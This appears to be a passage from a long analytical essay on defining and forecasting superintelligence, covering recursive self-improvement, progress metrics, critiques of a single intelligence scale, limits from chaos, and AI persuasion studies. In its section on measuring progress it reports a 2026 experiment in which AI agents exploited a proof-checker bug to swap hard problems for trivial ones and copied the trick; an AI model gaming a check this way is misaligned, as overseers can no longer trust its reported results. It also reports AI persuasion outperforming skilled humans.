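Systems can also improve by training on data they produce. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without changing its basic design. It searched for good moves, trained on the results of that search, and then searched better because its first guesses had improved. Genewein and colleagues liken this to human culture, in which each generation starts with its predecessors' books and tools.

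The remaining mechanism is the division of labour. A group that specialises uses fewer resources for the same work and can use what it saves to support more specialists. Einstein couldn't have developed general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food, even with every physics book available. In today's AI groups, most gains come from working in parallel, and it is unclear whether specialisation will ever matter as much to them as it did to people.

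AI already helps write research code and design chips, which are weak forms of recursive improvement. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that OpenAI expects AI systems to do a significant part of its research by March 2028.

### What could slow progress

Genewein and colleagues list seven obstacles to the transition from AGI to ASI. They can't say which would slow progress and which might stop it for years.

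| Obstacle | How it would slow progress | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Developers run out of good human-made data | Simulations, data from AI systems, methods that need less data |
| Economic and natural resources | Money, chips or energy can't keep pace | Income from AI, greater efficiency, more infrastructure |
| Limits of neural networks | The present approach can't reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI help |
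| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | Models recombine human concepts but can't form new ones | Learning from direct interaction with the world, or large groups of AI systems |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can measure general ability above human level | Automatically generated tests, open-ended scientific goals |
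| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, public opposition or regulation hold developers back | Economic and military competition |

The abstraction barrier, a hypothesis of Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's co-writers, concerns how AI systems form new concepts. A modern model trained on as much text as today, but only on scientific knowledge from before Newton, seems very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would have no calculus and no concept of universal gravitation. Current models learn such concepts from people, who took centuries to find them. If AI systems must discover new concepts by observing and testing the physical world, their progress may depend more on the speed of experiments than on the speed of computers.

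The thought experiment is suggestive, but it compares a single model with all of later science. No individual in 1650 could have reached general relativity either. A fairer comparison would give a large group of such models laboratories and centuries of simulated time, and nobody knows what they would find.

**Measuring progress.** A developer can improve a system quickly only if it can tell better versions from worse ones. When the work is superhuman, the developer can't check answers against those of human experts, and automatic tests have flaws that a capable system may exploit. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the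 organisers and staged a boycott. Training a new model on the scores alone would have rewarded the cheating.

A voluntary slowdown has already happened on a small scale. OpenAI states that in September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, even though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Earlier that month, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped the industry would slow down. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a lasting slowdown is likely without international agreement, because competitors gain from carrying on.

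### Whether growth can keep accelerating

The most dramatic forecasts rely on recursive improvement producing hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, rather than the same time as in exponential growth. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No physical process can do this, so growth must slow at some point. The disagreement is about how far AI would have advanced by then.

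The philosopher David Thorstad criticises the idea in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He points out that it requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are far beyond human level. He considers this a strong claim that needs strong evidence, and he finds the usual arguments for it too weak. Genewein and colleagues cite him and agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption.

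Thorstad gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A single slow step can also hold back a process in which everything else has sped up. If waiting for experiments takes a tenth of the time needed for each advance, research would be only ten times faster even if AI made the rest instantaneous. Hardware and energy also run into physical limits. Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. The computing power available to chess programs grew exponentially for decades, while their ratings rose by roughly the same number of points each year.

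Genewein and colleagues use figures to address the objection that new ideas are getting harder to find. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after about fifteen months.

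That reply is weaker than it looks, because the difficulty of research depends on how much researchers have already discovered. Artificial researchers who made discoveries ten times faster would also reach the harder problems ten times sooner. But if transistor numbers doubled about twenty times in that period, each doubling needed roughly 15% more researchers than the last. If each doubling of computing power lets a company run twice as many artificial researchers, the supply grows much faster than that, so on these numbers the shortage of ideas alone would not prevent acceleration. Thorstad's point about slow steps seems more serious, since extra researchers don't make a chip factory faster to build or an experiment faster to run.

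Even in his chess example, steady gains in rating were enough to carry programs past every human player. Slow growth in intelligence would make an explosion less likely, but it could still lead to a superintelligence by DeepMind's standard, only later and with more warning.

*OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, published by Free Press Journal, reports that OpenAI found its models improving at prediction much faster in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Pachocki thinks a rush of fundamental advances could come "as soon as 2027". However, the acceleration so far is not a clear case of AI improving itself, and OpenAI is the only source for claims about its internal progress.

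### What the trends measure

Pachocki proposes tracking AI with a single number. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a very large body of data. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its log-perplexity is

−(1/N) × Σ log p

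where N is the number of tokens in the test and p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. OpenAI measures this on code from its own internal collection that it kept out of training.

GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI reports that its models gained transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems the company had been posing for over a year. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and the model at 0.76 about 47%. This modest improvement in prediction accompanied a very large change in what the models could do.

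OpenAI did not foresee which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. The score may therefore track improvement but not how close systems are to any threshold defined by tasks.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. Companies use different training data and tests, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without changing its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, although it was far more capable. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came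 from later stages of training and from reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact, which thezvi doubts but doesn't rule out.

Another problem with using perplexity to limit superintelligence "relative to people" is that people are bad at predicting the next token. In a 2022 study, Shlegeris and colleagues found that humans did this less accurately than even quite small language models. By this measure, AI surpassed people years ago, when nobody considered it superintelligent.

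METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure closer to ordinary work. It records how long skilled people need for each task and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2025 METR reported that this "time horizon" had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and might have grown faster in 2024. The best model tested for that report had a horizon of about an hour.

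Going from one hour to the 400 million hours of work in DeepMind's example would take nearly 29 doublings. That is about 17 years at seven months per doubling, or under ten years at four months, which is closer to the pace of METR's newest models at the time. These figures mostly show how sensitive the answer is to the rate. METR's tasks are mainly self-contained programming and research problems, and success half the time is far from reliable. Its horizon also refers to one person's work, while DeepMind's group can divide a problem among thousands. As models improve, METR also needs longer tasks and people willing to spend weeks completing them for comparison.

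Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, have helped to develop benchmark stitching, a method that combines many tests into one scale. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, much as a rating system can compare chess players who have never played each other. It can track progress after models reach top marks on an early test, as long as harder tests exist. Genewein and colleagues consider it a sound basis for extrapolation. They also report that models are reaching top marks on tests faster and faster, and that nobody has yet designed a practical test of general ability in the superhuman range. The trend is therefore easiest to measure below the thresholds for superintelligence.

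### A definition that moves with the forecast

The main weakness of endpoint definitions is that they change when the forecast does. If superintelligence means whatever present research will produce, then systems slightly better than those of 2026 would count as superintelligent if progress stopped there. Most developers avoid this by adding a comparison with people, but they can change the comparison from one document to the next. OpenAI has compared superintelligence with AGI, with people who have AI assistance and, in its 2023 forecast, with experts and a large corporation.

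Companies have commercial reasons to choose their threshold carefully, since a low one lets them announce a success and a distant one lets them keep raising money to reach it. The Washington Times (2025) repeats a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as technology that earns $100 billion in profit. An unremarkable product could meet that definition if enough people bought it, while a brilliant system would not if its owner gave it away.

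Some evidence counts against the suspicion that developers always lower the standard for superintelligence. OpenAI claims in *AI progress and recommendations* that its systems can outperform the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions. It could have called this superintelligence, but it wrote that AI systems were still "spikey" and had serious weaknesses. DeepMind chose a standard so high that it is unlikely to help sell products in the near future.

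Defenders of endpoint definitions can also reply that forecasts can be checked, unlike a theoretical maximum that no machine can reach. People will know by the end of 2027 whether *AI 2027* had the right year, can check in March 2028 how much of OpenAI's research its systems do, and will be able to see by 2033 whether AI exceeds expert skill in most domains. If a model scores 0.69 on OpenAI's test and nothing remarkable follows, Pachocki's expectation will have been wrong.

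The reply works only for definitions written down precisely before the evidence arrives. Pachocki's number is easy to check but doesn't compare the system with humans. DeepMind's definition sets a clear human standard, but the test is too expensive for anyone to run. A usable compromise might be to fix a list of hard problems now, keep it secret from the companies whose systems will be tested on it, and record how long groups of experts took to solve comparable problems. This test would cover only a small part of what people do, but no company could change it after seeing its own results.

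## The objection that intelligence is not one scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny that all minds can be ranked on one scale of intelligence without arbitrary choices. They point out that predictions of an "intelligence explosion" sometimes rely on such a scale, because a curve of exponentially growing intelligence needs a quantity on its vertical axis. Without such a scale, it makes little sense to ask when AI will pass the human level or by how much.

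### Abilities that differ in kind

Unlike people, dolphins can find fish in murky water by listening for echoes, but they can't learn long division. It is easy to say which is better at each task but much harder to say which is better overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it would be unfair for a dolphin to blame us for our poor skills in its environment, and that we make the same mistake when we treat the tasks people happen to be good at as the standard for general intelligence.

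Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general the more kinds of goals and environments it covers. The Legg–Hutter measure starts from almost the same idea, but they doubt that anyone can turn it into a number without making arbitrary choices. There is no correct way to sort all possible goals and environments into types or to decide how much each type should count. One formula might give a system a general intelligence score of 3.56, while an equally plausible formula gives it a very different score.

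Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman skill with mistakes few people would make. A program that labels pictures may recognise thousands of objects and still confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. Experiments in 2019 showed that such programs respond consistently to image features that people can't see, so the mistake may come from an unfamiliar method rather than the lack of one. People have blind spots too, as optical illusions show. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one absurd error is weak evidence against a system's general ability. A high IQ score is equally weak evidence for that ability, because any link between IQ scores and wider abilities has been found only in people.

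Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and three co-authors go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* and deny that human intelligence is general at all. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but cheap software easily beats him. LeCun and his co-authors infer that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. Evolution prepared people for walking and seeing, which feel easy but are hard to program, and left them poor at many tasks that are easy for computers.

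Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected in December 2025 that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors reply that people have so little of all three that they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The reply seems right about what people achieve in a lifetime, but it leaves open whether "general" should refer to that or to what they could achieve without such limits.

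LeCun and his co-authors also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which holds that no single learning method works best on every problem. Suppose a program has to guess the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones that begins 0, 0, 0. Half of all such sequences continue with 0 and half with 1, so no rule for guessing beats any other on average. But the theorem doesn't rule out one system beating people at every problem they care about, because those problems are not a random sample of all possible problems.

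Their more practical argument is that resources are limited. A system that divides its capacity among many tasks will tend to do worse at each than a specialist with the same resources, and training on one task can even harm performance on another. They therefore don't expect the same AI to predict protein structures and fold laundry. But a system could do worse than the best specialist program at every task and still beat every human at all of them.

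They would replace AGI as the goal of research with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They propose to measure it by how quickly it learns. The goal is demanding, because a system that reached it could in time surpass people at everything they do, as Good's ultraintelligent machine would. Measuring learning speed also leaves open how to weight different tasks, because one system might learn languages faster and another surgery.

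### Comparing minds that have many abilities

Defenders of an overall ranking can answer that a weighted average will rank any two agents, however many abilities they have. Suppose a person scores 50 in mathematics and 70 in navigating an unfamiliar building, while an AI system scores 90 and 20. With equal weights, the person leads by 60 to 55. If mathematics counts twice as much, the system leads by 67 to 57. In this example, the choice of weights decides who is more intelligent, which is what Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to.

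The choice of weights doesn't always matter much. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. It seems reasonable to call one agent more intelligent overall when every sensible weighting agrees, and to decline to rank the two when sensible weightings disagree. The resulting ranking is incomplete, but it still places an engineer above a calculator. A purpose can also settle the weights. Someone worried about attacks on power grids has good reason to weight hacking more heavily than poetry.

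A system that is ahead on every relevant ability can be ranked higher without weighting the abilities. If a later AI system scores 90 in mathematics and 80 in finding its way, it beats the person in the example under any weighting. Bostrom's definition, which requires a system to exceed humans greatly in "virtually all domains of interest", works in nearly this way, since it calls for a separate comparison in each domain without adding up the results.

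This is the best reply to the argument that abilities differ in kind, but "virtually all" allows exceptions, and people would have to judge whether an exception matters. A system that led in 95 domains out of 100 might be harmless or dangerous depending on the other five. The reply also doesn't support claims that a system is a thousand times more intelligent than a person, or extrapolations of a curve of general intelligence, because those do need a scale.

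Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a system that outperforms people in every ability unlikely, though they don't call the idea meaningless. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as brains and AI systems have different architectures. People can test this forecast one ability at a time.

### Correlations between benchmarks

People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, so a single score summarizes their abilities better than it would if those abilities varied independently. Psychologists have observed this pattern since 1904 and call the common factor *g*. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

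The pattern is stronger in AI models. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) uses a public leaderboard from July 2026 to compare 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks in areas such as science, coding and paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks always ranked the models identically. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result from the same leaderboard, so the two results are not fully independent. Ryan Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier and much larger study by Ilić and Gignac.

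| Study | Models or configurations | Benchmarks | Variation that one factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages come from slightly different statistical methods, but they are all evidence against the claim that a single score gives almost no information about a current model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the benchmark-stitching method, also finds that one number per model predicts benchmark scores well, but warns that one number can't fully describe a model. Burnham found a second pattern in almost the same data, strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, and named it "Claudiness" because it is common in Anthropic's Claude models.

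Part of the correlation reflects progress over time. Companies build each model to improve on the last, so later models are better at most things than early ones. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from his five benchmarks, the main factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar correction, and his estimate of the main factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from about 75% to 60%, although his sample was too small to be sure that the share had dropped. A substantial general factor remained in both studies.

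Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is weakening as companies build models that specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024. But the earlier group had eight models and the later one only four, and he treats the result as provisional. Zhu's much larger 2026 sample still has a dominant factor, though on different benchmarks.

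Zhu tested how much a single score leaves out by predicting models' results on each of four economic benchmarks from their results on the other eleven. An average of those eleven explained about 77% of the variation, and a set of three factors explained about 81%. This small advantage disappeared when he used a different family of prediction methods, which fitted the data less well.

Results on different tests can correlate without one underlying ability causing them all. Countries that win many Olympic medals in swimming also tend to win many in cycling, because large, rich countries do well at both, so there is no need to assume a general sporting ability. AI models share much of their training data and often a similar design, which could also make their results correlate. Krakauer therefore distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary from *g* as a single mental capacity, and the summary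 can be useful even if the capacity does not exist.

A larger gap in the reply is that correlations among models don't put models and people on the same scale. Researchers have reported a general factor in mice, but a mouse's rank among mice can't be used to compare it with an octopus. Someone who solves hard physics problems can almost certainly fold a shirt, but the same can't be inferred about an AI system from its physics results. The correlations help rank current models against each other, but deciding whether a system is superintelligent requires comparing it with people.

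The choice of benchmarks may also exaggerate the agreement. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its result partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the easiest tasks to measure are the least like professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers on the American bar exam, which mostly tests recall of legal knowledge. Preparing a legal filing takes judgement and has no single correct answer, so benchmarks rarely include it.

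### Power, tools and institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people worried about AI's effects should ask about power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Most of this added power comes from accumulated knowledge, technology and large organisations such as governments. They write that modern humans are in a sense "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology.

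In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. They make an exception for tasks such as chess, where speed matters so much that a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think such tasks are rare. In a nuclear reactor, for example, automatic tools make the fastest adjustments while people control the whole plant. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

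Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the word "superintelligence" merges two steps. Growing capability might give AI systems more power, and growing power might lead to a loss of human control. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they think people can keep capable systems from gaining power by limiting what those systems have access to. In their account, those who fear superintelligence doubt this and try to give powerful systems the right goals.

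The comparison with our ancestors shows that power can grow enormously while brains stay the same. Intelligence still matters, though. Chimpanzees have had just as long to develop technology and have got no further than simple tools, such as stones for cracking nuts. Something about human minds allowed people to accumulate tools and institutions. An AI system that could invent and use tools might accumulate them too.

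The comparison between AI and people assisted by AI also depends on whether the AI cooperates. If it does, and people have time to consult it, they can do at least as well as the AI by copying its answers. People trying to stop that AI couldn't rely on its help and would have only their other tools, including any AI systems they still trusted.

None of the replies about ranking addresses the point about power. Weighted averages, leads in every domain and correlated benchmarks all concern capability, and a system could outperform people at every cognitive task while having access to almost nothing. The objection is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, which already includes a claim about power.

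Narayanan and Kapoor limit their account to a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and say they don't know what would come after it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 follow-up, they compare their view with *AI 2027* and explain why a middle ground between the two is hard to find. They are expanding the essay into a book they plan to publish in 2027.

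### Better equipment or a new kind of mind

Other critics agree that AI systems will outperform people but deny that this takes a new kind of mind. Explanations of what would make a system superintelligent usually mention faster processing, a larger memory, many copies that share what they learn, and the ability to improve itself. These critics think such advantages would only make a system better at the kinds of thinking that people already do.

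People who raise this objection think the word "superintelligence" makes people fatalistic by suggesting a mind that nobody could understand. They would instead prepare for AI systems that make familiar mistakes at great speed and scale. An employee with contradictory instructions might do some damage before a colleague noticed. An AI system with the same instructions and control of a power grid could do much more damage in the same time, without being any wiser than the employee. People can study such faults in current systems and build monitoring to catch them.

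According to one version of the argument, there are only eight possible basic ways for a mind to deal with constraints, such as limited resources or missing information. Self-improvement could make a system better at using these eight but could never add another. Even if the list is complete, it doesn't limit ability very much, because it covers both a mouse and a physicist, and the difference between those two is large enough to matter.

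These critics also argue that an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time, so a result that no person could ever understand would not be intelligent. But "enough time" may be longer than anyone has. In 2016, three computer scientists used a supercomputer to settle a problem about Pythagorean triples, and the proof took up about 200 terabytes. A person can check any single step, but reading the whole proof at a thousand characters a minute, without sleep, would take about 380,000 years. A supervisor who has a week to approve an AI system's plan gains little from knowing that she could understand it given enough time.

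The better-equipment argument is mainly an objection to Bostrom's idea of quality superintelligence. But he required only that such a system do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, and good enough equipment might be sufficient for that. His speed and collective forms of superintelligence are better equipment by definition, and so is most of Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Someone could accept the argument and still expect a superintelligence under most of the definitions in use, though they might call it something else.

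### Replacing intelligence with specific tasks

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, proposes dropping the general notion of intelligence and studying only the tasks that an argument about risk depends on. He notes that, as in Good's argument, an intelligence explosion needs only the abilities that help a system improve itself. Bostrom lists only six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Statistics and computer science are more useful for judging how hard it is to improve at a well-defined task than at intelligence in general.

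Bostrom models the growth of intelligence as

dI/dt = O / R

where I is intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. He gives no units for any of them. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall adds the possibility that recalcitrance rises too. If a system that is twice as intelligent puts in twice the effort, but its next improvement is also twice as hard, it improves only at a steady rate.

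Benthall takes prediction as his example because hacking and manipulation both depend on it. In his model, a system starts with prior beliefs about which hypotheses are likely and updates them by Bayes' rule as data arrive. It can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only as far as its hardware allows. It can't improve its prior beliefs intelligently without evidence, and whatever it learns from evidence counts as data. To keep improving, it needs more hardware or better data, both of which must come from the outside world. Benthall infers that a system couldn't cause an intelligence explosion just by rewriting its own code, though he says his argument is not decisive.

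The limits he identifies are real, but he doesn't estimate how far current systems are from reaching them. He also considers a system improving itself without outside help, while an AI company would keep buying chips and collecting data for it. His conclusion therefore applies more to an isolated program than to the recursive improvement that companies now describe.

His method is more useful than this result. Someone who wants to know whether a system could break into a bank can test its hacking without deciding how intelligent it is, which avoids disputes about how much each ability should count. But a list of tasks drawn up in advance may omit the one that turns out to matter. The correlations between benchmarks help here, because they suggest that a model that improves sharply on the listed tasks has probably also improved on some that nobody thought to list.

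## How much power greater intelligence would bring

People can agree about what a system could do on cognitive tasks and still disagree about how much it could change in the world. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to win almost any contest with humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people already perform many important tasks close to the limit of what anyone could do, so a more intelligent system could do only slightly better at them. How far a system could exceed human performance probably varies a lot from task to task, and researchers have measured this for a few tasks.

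### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of labour or capital its marginal return. An air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring another pilot. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei applies this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. He rejects both the view that a superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little.

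Amodei lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent system. Work in the physical world takes time, because cells need time to grow and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and institutions can delay a technology that works, as he thinks they did with nuclear power. Finally, no system can break the laws of physics.

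Suppose a drug takes 14 years to develop. Researchers spend four years thinking and ten years testing five compounds, one after another for two years each, until the last one works. A system that thought instantly but tested the same compounds would still need ten years. If it also chose the right compound first, it would need only two. Slow experiments therefore limit a system less if its intelligence lets it run fewer of them. How many it can skip depends on how well the existing data identify the right compound.

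Amodei is optimistic about what greater intelligence could do in biology. He estimates that the field makes about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of its progress. He thinks more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often, partly because the same few scientists often make several and partly because some discoveries came long after they were possible. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes.

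The CRISPR case does suggest that the missing piece was an idea. But Amodei's examples are all successes, so they don't show how often good ideas failed for lack of data or instruments. Scientists who make several discoveries may also have better laboratories than their colleagues. His examples support high returns to intelligence in parts of biology, but hardly a specific multiplier such as ten.

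He also expects most of the limits to be severe at first but weaken over time. A system might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or help physicists build a bigger accelerator sooner. This seems plausible, but the list is hard to use as a forecast without an estimate of how long it would take to get around each limit.

The limits also depend on the system's goals. Amodei assumes that a well-behaved AI would obey the law and avoid harming people, so it would wait for a clinical trial to finish. A hostile system would have no such reason to wait, but people would try to stop it.

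All five of these limits lie outside the mind. François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, thinks intelligence itself also has a limit. In tweets that Noahpinion quotes, he describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, which matters less and less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. He accepts that clever individuals are not quite at the bound. AIXI's optimality gives some support to the idea of a bound, but nobody knows how far below it people are, so Chollet could be right about the bound and machines could still have a lot of room for improvement.

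### Chaos and steering

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, look for tasks at which even unlimited intelligence would help little. They wrote the post for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. They imagine a system with any amount of memory and computing power, subject only to the laws of physics, so its limits also apply to any weaker system.

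People can be close to the limit at a task because it is easy, like noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that nobody can do it well. Heninger and Johnson study the hard kind, and their main example is predicting chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at size e₀ and doubles every T days, then after t days its size is

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/T)

Once the error reaches some size E, the forecast is useless. This happens after

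t = T × log₂(E / e₀)

days. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would divide e₀ by 1,000. Since log₂(1,000) is about 10, they would extend the forecast by about 2 × 10 = 20 days. Making the measurements another thousand times more precise would add only another 20 days.

The two-day doubling time for errors is an assumption, though it is close to meteorologists' estimates for large weather systems. In practice, better measurement would extend forecasts by less. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features of the atmosphere double much faster and then spread to larger ones, so each improvement in measurement adds less time than the last. Heninger and Johnson write that forecasts become useless after about ten days, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human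 forecasters* puts the limit set by chaos at about 15 days. On those figures, even the best possible instruments and computers would add only about five days.

A chaotic system can still be predictable in some ways. January in London will probably be colder than July, even though no one can say whether it will rain there on a given day next January. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. In some chaotic systems, however, the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

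Several commenters on the post replied that intelligent agents do more than predict. People cope with the weather partly by preparing for whatever comes, and an expert pinball player tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it, away from the parts of the table where its path becomes chaotic.

Suppose the error in an object's position doubles every second. If nobody intervenes, an error of one millimetre grows to about a metre in ten seconds. But a controller that checks the position every second and pushes the object back to within a millimetre of its target never lets the error exceed two millimetres. It can do this indefinitely while predicting only one second ahead.

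Chaos can even reduce the force needed to steer a system, because a small push has a large effect later. Amodei gives the motion of three bodies under gravity as an example of something that even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people can. Yet in the early 1980s NASA engineers used small engine burns and repeated passes by the Moon to send an old satellite, ISEE-3, to a comet it had not been designed to visit.

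The reply is good, but steering requires continual access to the system, so chaos limits an AI that only answers occasional questions more than one that controls machinery directly. One commenter also points out that other agents can steer too. A guard who checks a room every minute can undo a carefully planned disturbance without understanding the plan.

Another commenter objects that Heninger and Johnson merge the claim that an AI would not be omniscient with the claim that it would have little advantage over humanity. The commenter's example is an AI that could do the work of ten trillion clever people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal. It would not be omniscient either, but nobody would say it had little advantage over humanity. The objection seems right, since we can infer little about a system's other abilities from a limit on one kind of prediction.

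Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour impossible to predict, which might make people harder to manipulate. But even if no system could foresee exactly what one person will do next month, a persuader can ask questions, adjust to the answers and come back later, or speak to a million people and need only a small share to agree.

### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, they say that both tasks have a high "irreducible error", which nobody can avoid because the outcomes are partly random. They think people are already close to that limit, which leaves little room for improvement. They expect teams of people to be especially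 hard to beat at forecasting.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

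Except for the randomly chosen members of the public, the human persuaders had a financial reason to try hard, since the best in each group could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Persuaders | Number | Average shift compared with the control group |
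|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | six models | about 13 points |

The debaters' coaching consisted of eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance. In the first two experiments, no individual persuader's estimate was higher than the AI average.

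The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7). These limits also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and inaccurate claims were about as effective as accurate ones.

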